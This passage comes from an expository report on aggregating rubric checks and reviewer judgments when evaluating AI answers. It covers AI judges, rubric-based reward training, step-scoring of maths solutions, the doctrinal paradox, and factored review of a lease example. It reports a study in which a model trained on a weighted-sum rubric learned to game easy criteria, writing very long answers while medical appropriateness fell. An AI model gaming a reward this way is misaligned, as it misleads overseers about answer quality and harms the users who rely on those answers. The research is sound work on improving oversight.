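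Allowing one failed check lets many more good answers pass, but it can also let through many more flawed ones. Suppose an answer has one flaw, which one of the ten checks catches 80% of the time, while the other nine wrongly fail 5% of answers, as before. If every check must pass, the list rejects 87% of such flawed answers. Allowing one failure raises the share of good answers that pass from 60% to 91%, but the list then rejects only 31% of the flawed ones. The drop is much smaller if checks overlap. If three of the ten checks would each catch the flaw 80% of the time, the list still rejects 93% of flawed answers when it allows one failure.

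The main experiment by Asgari and colleagues shows how many more correct reports a judge can accept when one failed check is allowed. They created 12 fictional sets of cloud-computing accounts, each with planted security problems, and 108 reports on them, of which 36 were correct and 72 were flawed. An AI model wrote a rubric of about eight yes/no checks for each set of accounts, and an AI judge applied them. When every check had to pass, the judge accepted two of the 36 correct reports (5.6%). Allowing one "no", with the same answers to the individual checks, raised this to 25 (69.4%). The AI model had also reworded the rubric three times to try to improve it, but the acceptance rate when every check had to pass stayed at 5.6%.

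The strict result was so poor because the rubric included requirements that weren't part of the task. One check, for example, required the report to recommend turning off public access, although the agent's job was only to report the problem. Most correct reports therefore failed at least one check, however carefully the judge read them. A rubric written by hand accepted 97.2% of the correct reports under the strict rule, so a looser rule could hardly improve the result.

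Asgari and colleagues also counted *unique catches*, the flawed reports that failed only one check and so would get through if the rule allowed one failure. One of their rubrics, which the AI model had revised after seeing 36 labelled reports, caught all 72 flawed reports and accepted 83.3% of the correct ones. But 24 of the 72 were unique catches. If the rule allowed one failure, the rubric would catch only 67% of the flawed reports and accept at most six more correct ones.

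Before loosening a strict rule, it helps to know which checks cause the false rejections. Asgari and colleagues measured this with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. Under an all-must-pass rule, the checks that fail a report share the credit or blame equally. For example, three checks that fail a flawed report each get a third of the credit for catching it, while a check that alone fails a correct report gets all the blame. The split is equal because the Shapley value is calculated as if the checks were added in a random order. The first failing check to be added changes the verdict, and each failing check is equally likely to be first.

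A check with much blame and little credit is a good candidate for removal. Checks have to be removed one at a time, with a new calculation after each removal, because two checks that catch the same flaw may each look unnecessary even though removing both would let the flaw through. A check can also have no credit just because none of the labelled reports contained the flaw it is meant to catch.

### Changing the weights in an average

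Qian and colleagues, whose study of rubric trees also used AI judges, found that the combination rule made little difference. They kept the criteria and judgments fixed and changed only how the scores were combined. When they weighted each criterion by importance, one judge picked the better of two answers 73.2% of the time and another did so 73.0% of the time. Combining the scores branch by branch, or using a different weighting scheme, changed these figures by −1.67 to +0.27 percentage points.

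This doesn't contradict the result of Asgari and colleagues, because the two studies changed different things. Qian and colleagues compared only averages. Changing the weights in an average moves an answer's score a little, so the choice between two answers changes only if their scores were already close. Asgari and colleagues removed a veto that had failed a whole report for one failed check. They also needed a verdict on each report, not a comparison. A rule that is uniformly too strict may still rank answers correctly, but it will reject nearly all of them.

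Better weights can still help somewhat. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give an example in which a wrong answer about the capital of France outscores the correct one when all criteria count equally, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. They asked an AI model which of two criteria was more important, for every pair and in both orders. They ignored any preference that changed with the order and calculated the weights that best fitted the rest. On six sets of paired answers, their weights beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Asking a model to assign all the weights at once helped little and sometimes made things worse. They chose the method's two settings separately for each set of answers, which may have inflated the results a little.

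Weights can also reflect how reliable each judgment is. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, asked an AI judge about each criterion in six wordings. They gave a criterion less weight if the judge's answers changed with the wording, and used about 2,000 labelled judgments to decide how much less. With one of their judges, this raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.2% on one set of paired answers and from 62.5% to 75.9% on another. In their example, the judge compares a kind answer and a curt one to someone nervous about an interview. It wrongly credits the curt answer with an empathetic tone, and that single uncertain judgment decides the comparison.

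For human reviewers, the equivalent would be to give less weight to checks on which they disagree. That might help with choosing the better of two answers, but it would be dangerous for the lease. If reviewers agreed about the clause and the notice but were divided about the rent, giving the rent less weight would raise the answer's score, even though the rent would be the requirement most likely to defeat the answer.

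Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, a study from 2026, explains that a judge's scores can differ more between good and bad answers on some criteria than on others, and those criteria then contribute more to the total. The same could happen with people. If credences for the notice range from 0.1 to 0.9 while those for the rent stay between 0.4 and 0.6, the notice will largely determine the average. Converting every credence into a pass or fail solves this, but gives many answers the same score.

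Meshkov (2026), in *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation*, proposes an average with adjustable strictness, the *power mean*:

*M* = ((*x*₁*ᵖ* + … + *xₙᵖ*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull it down more, until in the limit it equals the lowest score. In Meshkov's example, an AI system correctly lists three symptoms of a heart attack but then recommends seeing a therapist when the patient needs to go to hospital at once. Three of its four statements are right, so the ordinary average is 0.75, but Meshkov thinks an expert would give it between 0.3 and 0.5. The power mean is 0.56 with *p* = 0.5 and 0.32 with *p* = 0.25. For a technical-support system that gives two standard tips and one harmless extra, Meshkov thinks the ordinary average of 0.67 is too strict.

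It is sensible to make strictness depend on the use, but the evidence that this formula improves scores is weak. Its scores for whether answers were faithful to their sources had a rank correlation of 0.667 with human ratings, compared with 0.676 for RAGAS, a widely used tool that simply calculates the share of supported statements. The power mean also can't account for doubts that add up. For the means in the lease example, it gives about 0.67 at any setting, because it can't fall outside the range of the scores, which is 0.63 to 0.70.

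### When an AI system learns from the rule

In these comparisons, the answers already existed and only the scoring changed. The rule matters more when an AI system has learned to score highly under it. In reinforcement learning with rubrics, an AI judge marks a model's answers against a list of criteria, and the model learns to write answers that earn higher scores. The score is usually a weighted sum of the marks for each criterion.

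*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports what happened when a small model learned to answer medical questions in this way. The researchers measured *coverage*, the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and *appropriateness*, the score on physician-written criteria not used in training. An AI judge scored both from 0 to 100. The table shows averages over three training runs.

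| How the model's marks were combined | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten criteria, one all-or-nothing block | 36.9 | 33.5 |

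Training with a weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When told "My baby has a fever", the model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. This is probably because a weighted sum gives an easy criterion as much credit as a difficult one of equal weight, so the model could score points for reminders to stay hydrated without getting the urgent decision right. In a test on the untrained model's answers, naming an extra medical item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

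All-or-nothing groups change what each criterion is worth. Under a weighted sum, meeting a criterion always adds its full weight to the score. In a group, the average gain from meeting a criterion is the weight of the whole group multiplied by the chance that all the other criteria in it pass. That gain is a fifth of the group's weight if the chance is 20%, and almost all of it if the others are nearly certain to pass. This rewards a model more for completing one group than for meeting the easy criteria in several.

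Putting the same criteria into such groups, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Changing the weights recovered none of it, and making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none. The all-or-nothing scoring may not have been essential, since a version that gave partial credit within each rewritten group scored 36.3, about the same. None of the better methods scored each criterion separately and then added up the results. The untrained model still did much better on appropriateness than the models trained with any of these methods.

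Putting all the checks in one block instead of groups causes a problem for training. The model writes a set of answers to each question and learns from the differences between their scores. With a single block, every answer got the same score in about two thirds of these sets, so the model could learn nothing from them. This matters less to a reviewer who wants a verdict on one finished answer and doesn't need partial credit.

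### Grading mathematics step by step

In mathematics, researchers have compared combination rules by having AI models score each step of a solution. They usually generate many solutions to a problem, calculate a score for each from its steps, and pick the one with the highest score. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an influential early study, defines a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. The obvious alternative is the lowest step score.

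In practice, the choice of rule has made little difference to accuracy. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) cites the 2023 study's finding that the lowest score and the product performed almost equally well. Its own test compared the product with using only the last step's score. For three small models, average accuracy differed by one percentage point or less.

This is probably partly because the models tend to be sure about each step. Suppose a solution has nine steps scored 0.98 and one scored 0.05. The lowest score is 0.05 and the product of the scores is 0.04, so both rules reject the solution. If all ten steps score 0.98, the lowest score is 0.98 and the product is 0.82, so both rules accept it. The rules disagree mainly when several steps have middling scores, as in the lease example. Human reviewers who give widely different credences will produce middling scores more often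 than a confident model does.

The type of score also limits which combination rule makes sense. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the step scores for models that classify each step as right or wrong, and takes the lowest score for models whose scores are ordinary numbers. Multiplication makes sense for probabilities, but not for scores on an arbitrary scale. For example, if scores can be negative, two bad steps at −1 multiply to a good score of +1.

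Averaging the steps can hide large differences between solutions, because it gives credit for valid steps even when they follow from a mistake. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), the weakest model on a mathematics benchmark scored about 77% as high as the top model when scores were averaged over steps. Under a stricter measure that penalised the first error in a solution, the gap between the top and bottom models was about 52%.

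Two rules with nearly equal accuracy can still choose different solutions. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) compared the product of a solution's *n* step scores with their *geometric mean*, the *n*th root of that product, which corrects for the number of steps. Each rule chose from the same 32 solutions to each of 500 problems. The product picked a correct solution for 372 problems and the geometric mean for 369, but they chose different solutions for 216 problems. Both solutions had the right answer in 149 of these cases, and only one did in 13, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed most of the disagreement.

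Zheng also tested the effect of omitting a necessary step by adding to the candidates a copy of an existing solution with one such step deleted. Across seven scoring models and two benchmarks, adding this copy changed the product's choice more often than the geometric mean's, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The difference ranged from 0.7 to 26.7 points, and in the two comparisons involving the Qwen-family scoring model it was small enough to be due to chance.

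Leaving out steps can raise the product, because each step multiplies the score by a number below 1. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, and nine give 0.63, while the geometric mean is 0.95 in both cases. Likewise, if the AI system never mentioned the rent and nobody added it to the list, the product of the lease answer's two remaining means would be 0.47 instead of 0.30. You couldn't detect the omission from the geometric mean either.

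### Choosing a rule

The best threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right. Accepting it risks a false acceptance, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*ₐ, where *C*ₐ is the cost of accepting a wrong answer. Rejecting it risks a false rejection, with an expected cost of *p* × *C*ᵣ. Accepting is cheaper when

*p* > *C*ₐ / (*C*ₐ + *C*ᵣ)

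Suppose the shopkeeper would owe £40,000 in rent after moving out by mistake, but could buy a release from the landlord for £5,000. The threshold is 40,000 / 45,000, or 0.89. With the mean credences, the chance that all three requirements hold is at most 0.63, however the requirements are related, so the shopkeeper shouldn't rely on the answer.

This calculation works only if *p* is a probability. The average of the three checks isn't one, so comparing 0.67 with 0.89 would be meaningless. A threshold of 0.5 is also too low for the individual checks, because three independent requirements with equal credences would need about 0.96 each to reach 0.89 overall. By the lower limit given earlier, 0.963 each would be enough even if the requirements weren't independent.

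Reviewers' credences also have to match how often they are right, and the film-review experiment suggests they often don't. AI judges have a similar problem. Asgari and colleagues had three Claude models rate reports from 1 to 5 and accepted only those that scored 5 on every quality. The models accepted 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2% of the correct reports because they differed in how readily they gave the top mark. Testing reviewers on answers whose correctness is already known is a better way to set a threshold.

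Such a test gives a false acceptance rate and a false rejection rate for each rule, and which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The rubric of Asgari and colleagues that caught all 72 flawed reports also rejected six of the 36 correct ones. Allowing one failure would let through 24 flawed reports and save at most six correct ones. The looser rule could be better only if a false rejection did more than four times as much harm as a false acceptance.

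The balance also depends on how many answers are wrong. If 90 out of 100 reports were correct, the strict rule would wrongly reject 15 of them, while the looser rule would let through only three or four of the 10 flawed ones. The looser rule could then be the better choice even if a false acceptance were four times as bad as a false rejection. For the same reason, the share of correct verdicts can be misleading when most of the test answers are wrong. The AI-written rubric that accepted 5.6% of correct reports would be right 89% of the time if 90% of the reports were flawed, but only 52% of the time if half were.

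Whoever runs the review should fix the whole rule before seeing the judgments, to avoid the problem Ought's 2020 team had when it picked its best settings afterwards. The rule should include the number of reviewers for each check, the method for calculating a percentile, the thresholds, and what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond.

A rule can also allow for a third outcome besides accepting and rejecting. The shopkeeper's adviser might decide in advance to have five people judge each requirement and to use the second-lowest credence, which is exactly the 25th percentile under the method Ought used. If that credence is at least 0.963 for all three requirements, the shopkeeper can move out. Otherwise, a solicitor reads the lease and the correspondence before anyone hands back the keys.

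## Voting on the steps or on the conclusion

In the lease table, each column is a requirement and each row is a reviewer. Reviewer A gave the three requirements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, so if the requirements are independent, A should put the chance that all three hold at only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. B and C gave the same three figures in a different order, so they should also arrive at 0.216. All three would advise the shopkeeper not to rely on the answer. But for each requirement, two of the three reviewers gave a probability above 0.5, so if the group votes on the requirements one at a time, they all pass and the answer is accepted.

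Under the *premise-based procedure*, a group votes on each step, and the results determine the conclusion. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, each member works out the conclusion from their own view of the steps, and the group votes only on the conclusion. In the lease example, the group accepts the answer under the first procedure because each requirement passes by two votes to one, but all three members vote to reject it under the second.

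### The doctrinal paradox

Legal scholars found this conflict in courts with several judges. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, imagined a defendant who asks three judges to reverse his conviction for two reasons: his confession was coerced, and the jury was improperly selected. Judge A accepts only the first reason, Judge B accepts only the second, and Judge C accepts neither. If the judges vote on each issue, both arguments lose two to one and the conviction stands. But two of the three judges think the trial was unfair and would have reversed the conviction if sitting alone.

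Kornhauser and Sager thought it unfair to uphold the conviction, since disagreement about what was wrong with the trial may not justify keeping somebody in prison. But they also saw an argument for voting on the issues. A court that settles what counts as a coerced confession can treat the next such case the same way, which is harder if its judges agree only on outcomes.

*The One and the Many* (1993) called the conflict the *doctrinal paradox* and argued that neither way of voting is always better. It suggested that judges who notice the conflict should hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing whether the outcome or the reasons matter more, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are.

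Courts have faced this problem. Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, describes *Arizona v. Fulminante*, in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a confession was coerced and whether it had affected the outcome of the trial. Of three justices whose votes Porello lists, one answered yes to both questions, one only to the first and one only to the second. *Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* (2010) reports that such conflicts have occurred many times in the Court's history and may explain how the justices voted in *Bush v. Gore*.

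### The discursive dilemma

List and Pettit (2002) showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the problem isn't specific to courts. They describe three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. The employees agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay.

| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
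|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

This is the same pattern as in the lease example. Each employee's answers are consistent, but the majority answers in the bottom row are not. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*, because the group has to choose between following the majority on every question and holding consistent views. It can stay consistent by overruling the majority on the conclusion or, just as well, on one of the premises.

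Georges Guilbaud pointed out in 1952, before the court cases, that majority rule can produce a "forbidden arrangement" of answers to logically connected questions (quoted in Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010, *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues*). List and Pettit later proved that changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem.

Their theorem concerns a group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, *P* and *Q*, along with "*P* and *Q*" and its negation. It assumes that each member's judgments are *complete* (the member accepts every proposition or its negation), *consistent* (never both) and *deductively closed* (the member accepts whatever follows from the propositions they accept). The theorem states that no voting rule can guarantee group judgments with these same three properties while meeting three conditions:

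- *Universal domain*: the rule works for any combination of judgments that rational members might hold.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which members hold which views.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

To see why, take three people. One accepts both *P* and *Q*, another accepts only *P*, and the last accepts only *Q*. Two people accept *P*, two accept *Q*, and two accept that *P* and *Q* are not both true. Under anonymity, only the number of supporters can matter, and under systematicity, the same number must produce the same result for every proposition. The group therefore has to accept all three statements or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "*P* and *Q*", which implies *P*, but it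 did not accept *P*.

The argument extends to larger odd-numbered groups by adding pairs of people, one who accepts both propositions and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three statements, so the three statements still have equal support. In even-numbered groups, a tie on one statement is enough to cause a problem, because when half the members accept "*P* and *Q*" and half reject it, the rule must accept both the statement and its negation, or neither.

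### Ways out

Every solution gives up something. A group can let one expert decide, which abandons anonymity. It can also use the premise-based procedure, which abandons systematicity because members vote only on the steps, not on the conclusion. This procedure works only if the members agree on which propositions are the steps.

Majority voting is also safe if the members can be arranged from left to right so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's judgments are as consistent as that person's. A rule that relies on this arrangement doesn't work for every combination of judgments, though. Reviewers would line up this way if they differed only in how strict they were. But general leniency explained very little of the disagreement among the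 HealthBench physicians, so reviewers' doubts probably won't fit this pattern.

A group can also require more than a simple majority and leave some questions open. List and Pettit report that a group voting on *k* propositions can avoid contradictions by accepting only those with more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes. The lease involves three requirements and a conclusion, so each needs more than three quarters of the votes, which means all three reviewers must agree. They don't all agree on any requirement, so those questions stay open, but they unanimously reject the conclusion. The group could tell the shopkeeper that the answer is unsafe, but not which requirement was the problem.

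The threshold works because fewer than 1/*k* of the members dissent from each accepted proposition, so at least one person must accept all of them. That person is consistent, so the accepted propositions are too. With simple majorities, any two winning sides share a member, but three might not. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, proves more generally that majority voting gives consistent results if the rules connecting the propositions can be written so that each links at most two of them. "If the tenant assigned the lease, the right to break has lapsed" is such a rule. But most arguments have steps like "If the clause covers the tenant and the notice arrived in time, the lease ends", which links three propositions, so a conflict is possible.

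### The same conflict with credences

List and Pettit's theorem covers only yes/no judgments, and they treat the pooling of credences as a separate problem. But the order of calculation matters for credences too. Suppose one reviewer gives two steps credences of 0.9 and 0.1, while another gives 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging each step first gives 0.5 for both steps, and their product is 0.25. If each reviewer first multiplies their two credences, both get 0.09, so the average is also 0.09.

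For two steps, the relationship is:

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

The *covariance* measures whether reviewers who rate one step highly also tend to rate the other highly. Here they do the opposite, so it is −0.16. If one reviewer had given 0.9 to both steps and the other 0.1 to both, it would be +0.16. Averaging first would still give 0.25, but multiplying first would give 0.41. For the lease, averaging first gives 0.30 and multiplying first gives 0.216. Taking medians instead of averages and then multiplying gives 0.58, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept an answer that every reviewer rates at 0.216.

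The figure of 0.25 is right if the average for each step is the best estimate and the steps are independent. The figure of 0.09 is right if exactly one reviewer has the correct probabilities for both steps and we have no idea which one. This might be true if the reviewers disagree about something that affects both steps, such as which version of the lease is in force. If they made separate mistakes, 0.25 is more reasonable.

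### How often the two procedures disagree

*The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) gives a simple model for estimating how often the procedures conflict. It assumes an odd number of reviewers and a conclusion that holds only if two steps are both true. Every reviewer has the same probability *θ*, above one half, of judging a step correctly. Reviewers judge independently of one another, and each reviewer judges the two steps independently.

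With three reviewers, the procedures give different verdicts only when one reviewer accepts both steps, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. If *θ* is 0.8, this happens 9.8% of the time when the conclusion is true and 2.5% of the time when exactly one of the steps is false. It becomes rarer as reviewers get better, and at *θ* = 0.9 the figures are 3.9% and 0.4%.

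List (2005), in *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, worked out when the probability of a conflict approaches 0 or 1 as a group grows. His results imply that in this model, if the conclusion is true, a conflict becomes almost certain in large groups when *θ* is below √0.5 (about 0.71) and almost impossible when it is above. Each reviewer then accepts both steps with probability *θ*², so at *θ* = 0.6, about 60% of a large group will accept each step but only about 36% will accept both. If the conclusion is false, the probability of a conflict approaches 0 as the group grows.

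More steps make a conflict more likely. If a true conclusion needs *s* steps, a reviewer accepts all of them with probability *θˢ*. A large group therefore avoids a conflict only if *θ* exceeds 0.84 for four steps or 0.93 for ten. The two procedures are thus most likely to disagree on long arguments, which are what researchers designed factored evaluation for.

List concluded that the paradox is likely to occur under plausible conditions. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, dropped the assumption that all reviewers are alike. In their model, an imaginary adversary chooses each reviewer's leanings from a given set to make a conflict as likely as possible, and the individual votes are then drawn independently at random. They proved that, under mild conditions, the probability of a conflict among *n* reviewers is zero, shrinks exponentially as *n* grows, shrinks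 in proportion to 1/√*n*, or stays roughly constant. The same four patterns apply if the adversary instead minimizes that probability. Their result covers any number of steps and any logical connection between the steps and the conclusion.

These results describe what happens as groups get larger, so we can learn little from them about a review with only a few people per check. There is also little data to compare them with. Liu and Xia note that groups such as courts often make these decisions in private and at high stakes, so researchers have few datasets for measuring how common the conflict is.

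### Which procedure is right more often

The case for voting goes back to the *Condorcet jury theorem*. Under the theorem, if the members of a group judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. The premise-based procedure applies this to every step, while the conclusion-based procedure applies it only to the conclusion. A reviewer who is usually right about each step may still be wrong about the conclusion more often than not.

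Suppose three reviewers judge an answer that must meet two requirements, and each reviewer is right about each requirement 80% of the time. A majority is right about each requirement with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. If the answer meets both requirements, the group therefore passes both with probability 0.896², or 80%. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each reviewer accepts a right answer with probability 0.8², or 0.64, and at least two of the three accept it with probability 70%. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

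| | Vote on the steps | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right answer | 80% | 70% |
| Accepts a wrong answer with one false requirement | 9% | 7% |
| Accepts a wrong answer with two false requirements | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Camps and colleagues point out that voting on the conclusion is always at least as strict as voting on the steps, because anyone who accepts the conclusion also accepts both steps. It makes fewer false acceptances and more false rejections. Alabert and Farré proved that if the two error rates count equally, voting on the steps is better for any number of reviewers and any *θ* above one half. If they count unequally, either method can be better.

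They also considered a compromise, in which a group accepts the conclusion if the people who accept both steps outnumber those who reject the first step, and also outnumber those who reject the second. Suppose that of seven people, three accept both steps, two accept only the first and two accept only the second. Under the compromise, the group accepts the conclusion, because three people accept both steps and only two reject each one. The group also accepts it under the premise-based procedure, but rejects it by four to three in a majority vote on the conclusion.

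In the example with three reviewers, the choice between the procedures depends on the one pattern of votes for which they give different verdicts. At *θ* = 0.8, that pattern is four times as likely when the answer is right as when one requirement is false. So if half of all answers are right and each wrong answer has one false requirement, the premise-based procedure is better unless a false acceptance costs more than four times as much as a false rejection. For the shopkeeper, it cost eight times as much, £40,000 against £5,000. The average loss per answer would be about £2,360 with votes on the steps and £2,110 with votes on the conclusion, compared with £2,500 for rejecting every answer.

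If the reviewers voted on the steps but had to be unanimous on both, the average loss would fall to about £1,930, so the shopkeeper need not prefer a vote on the conclusion. Under the model's assumptions, the number of votes for each step contains all the information the votes can give about whether the answer is right, so it doesn't matter who cast them. The conclusion vote did better than simple majorities on the steps only because it was stricter, and requiring unanimity makes the vote on the steps stricter too.

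The assumptions matter here. In the 2020 film-review experiment, most reviewers tended to believe false claims, so their chance of judging a bad step correctly could be below one half. If it is, adding reviewers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If some reviewers are much better than others, it also matters who cast each vote, because a person who is right about the notice is more likely to be right about the rent.

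Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, distinguish between reaching the truth for any reason and reaching it for the right reasons. If a group rejects the lease answer because it thinks the notice was late, when in fact the notice was on time and the rent was unpaid, its verdict is right for the wrong reason. Bovens and Rabinowicz use the jury theorem to show that the premise-based procedure is always better at reaching the truth for the right reasons. It is also usually better at reaching the truth for any reason, though the conclusion-based procedure is sometimes more reliable.

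This distinction matters if the shopkeeper wants to fix the problem rather than just know whether to move out. Paying the arrears might save the right to break, while sending the notice again would achieve nothing.

### When each reviewer sees one step

In factored evaluation, no reviewer judges the whole argument, so the reviewers can't vote on the conclusion and only the premise-based procedure is available. They also can't hold Kornhauser and Sager's metavote, because none of them can see that there is a conflict to vote on.

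The conflict can't show up in the data either. If nine different people had supplied the nine credences in the lease table, the columns would be the same but the rows would be meaningless. We could then rearrange the credences within each column so that Reviewer A gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, Reviewer B gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and Reviewer C gives 0.3 every time. Every pooling rule would still produce the same result for each requirement, but A and B would now put the whole answer at 0.58 and 0.65, so a majority would accept it. Nobody could tell from the nine judgments alone whether most reviewers would accept the whole answer or all would reject it.

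The step votes and a conclusion vote cannot conflict if the shares of reviewers who object to each step add up to less than one half. Suppose seven people judge each of three steps and one person objects to each. If the same seven had judged every step, at most three would object to anything. At least four would accept the whole answer, so a conclusion vote would agree with the step votes. This assumes that the people who judged one step are typical of those who judged the others. In the lease example, a third of the reviewers said each requirement was not met, so the shares add up to 1 and a conflict is possible.

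An inference check like the one in the 2020 experiment doesn't supply the missing view, because its reviewer assumes the subclaims are true. Porello observes that in the doctrinal paradox, only a minority of individuals draw the final inference themselves, and the group draws it for everyone. In factored evaluation, possibly nobody draws that inference.

How much this matters depends on why the reviewers disagree. If they make scattered, independent mistakes, the model suggests little is lost by voting on the steps, because those votes already contain the useful information. The 0.216 that each lease reviewer would have reached is then partly due to that reviewer's own mistake. But if a reviewer's judgments of several steps depend on the same piece of knowledge, keeping those judgments together can show which reviewer has that knowledge.

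### Do votes on the steps give better reasons?

One argument for voting on the steps is that it makes the group's reasons explicit. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, attribute a strong version of this argument to Pettit. On their reading, he thinks a group is justified in imposing a decision on its members only if it has democratically committed itself to the principles behind that decision, so when the votes on the reasons and the outcome conflict, the group should follow its votes on the reasons.

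They reply that this is implausible for many group decisions. In their example, Patricia and Lisa choose restaurants by the quality of the food, while Jane goes to whichever is closest, which is the bistro. Patricia thinks the bistro has the best food, and Lisa and Jane think the rib restaurant does. If the friends voted on the reasons, they would choose the rib restaurant, because most of them think quality should decide and most think the rib restaurant has the best food. But Patricia and Jane both want to go to the bistro, and it would be bizarre to overrule them.

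This objection is weak when applied to reviews of AI answers. The friends are expressing preferences, and nobody can be wrong about which restaurant they would rather visit. Reviewers are judging a question that has a right answer, so it makes sense to ask whether their reasons are sound. Voting on the steps also shows the shopkeeper which steps reviewers doubted. If a third doubted the rent, the shopkeeper can ask for a statement of the account.

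But the votes can make a group look more united than it is. A report on the lease could state that reviewers had approved the clause, the notice and the rent, and that the lease would therefore end. This would describe the votes accurately, but the shopkeeper would naturally assume that at least one reviewer found the whole argument convincing, though possibly none did. The report should give the vote count for each step, so readers can see when there were enough objections for a conflict to be possible.

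### A second group that judges the whole

A second group could also review the entire answer. This is practical for the lease, where a careful person can read all the documents. It is harder for the long answers that led people to split reviews, but the second group could review a random sample of them, which would at least show how often the two procedures disagree.

It would help if members of the second group also judged each step. Suppose they reject an answer that the first group accepted. If most of them also reject a particular step, the two groups disagree about that step, and somebody should look at it again. If a majority accepts each step, taken separately, but the group still rejects the answer, its members' doubts are spread across different steps, as in the lease table. The person running the review should decide in advance what to do in this case. When wrongly accepting an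 answer would have serious consequences, the safest choice is to treat the answer as undecided and ask an expert.

This comparison is only meaningful if a reviewer's overall verdict follows from their views on the steps. The theory assumes it does, but AI judges' verdicts don't always. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), Haoran Xu asked AI judges whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The instructions described the "conflicting" verdict in detail and told the judges not to choose a side in such cases. Four individual judges each wrongly chose "supports" or "refutes" for between 21.3% and 48.0% of the 150 claims that a dataset labelled as having conflicting evidence. A panel of three AI judges voting by majority did so for 18.7%.

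One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel chose "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

Xu then asked individual judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence for each claim really had two sides. Two judges' answers passed validity tests set in advance. These judges answered yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side, and for fewer than 12% of those on which they had rightly picked one. They could therefore often recognise a conflict that their verdicts did not reflect. Getting them to split the claim themselves before giving a verdict reduced the errors, but partly because they began to label one-sided evidence as conflicting. The exact rates depend on the dataset's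 labels, which Xu did not independently confirm.

Here a single judge's separate finding contradicts the same judge's verdict, whereas in the doctrinal paradox every individual is consistent and only the group contradicts itself. A panel of judges who contradict themselves in this way could reject the steps and accept the conclusion, which can't happen when every member is consistent and the conclusion needs every step.

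Xu tested only AI judges, but it would be easy to check human reviewers for the same problem. Members of the second group could record a credence for each requirement and then one for the whole answer. If someone gives the rent requirement a credence of 0.3 and the lease ending under the clause 0.7, the second figure is above the upper limit given earlier, so they have made a mistake. The person running the review could ask them to recheck both figures before counting their vote.

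## What a reviewer who sees one part cannot notice

When people review an answer in parts, they can approve a wrong answer without any of them making a mistake. The flaw may lie in a document that nobody received, or in the way the steps fit together. Adding reviewers to each check or using a stricter rule for combining their verdicts won't help, because each reviewer would be right to pass the step in front of them.

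### Flaws between the checks

Whoever prepares the checks chooses the documents for each check and can leave out the one that matters. Suppose the reviewer of the shopkeeper's notice receives the break clause, the letter and a receipt showing that the letter reached the landlord's office in time. An email elsewhere in the file gives a new address for notices, and under this lease a notice sent to the old address doesn't count. The reviewer has no reason to suspect that the email exists, just as the film reviewers in 2020 couldn't know that the rest of a review explained a quote away.

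A word can also change its meaning between two steps. Suppose the shopkeeper can leave only if the rent is paid, and the lease defines rent to include the service charge. One reviewer reads the lease and confirms that the right to leave depends on the rent being paid. Another finds every monthly payment in the bank statements and confirms that the rent is paid. Both are right about what they read, but the shopkeeper owes two years of service charge. The reviewer who checks whether the conclusion follows sees the same word in both subclaims and finds no gap.

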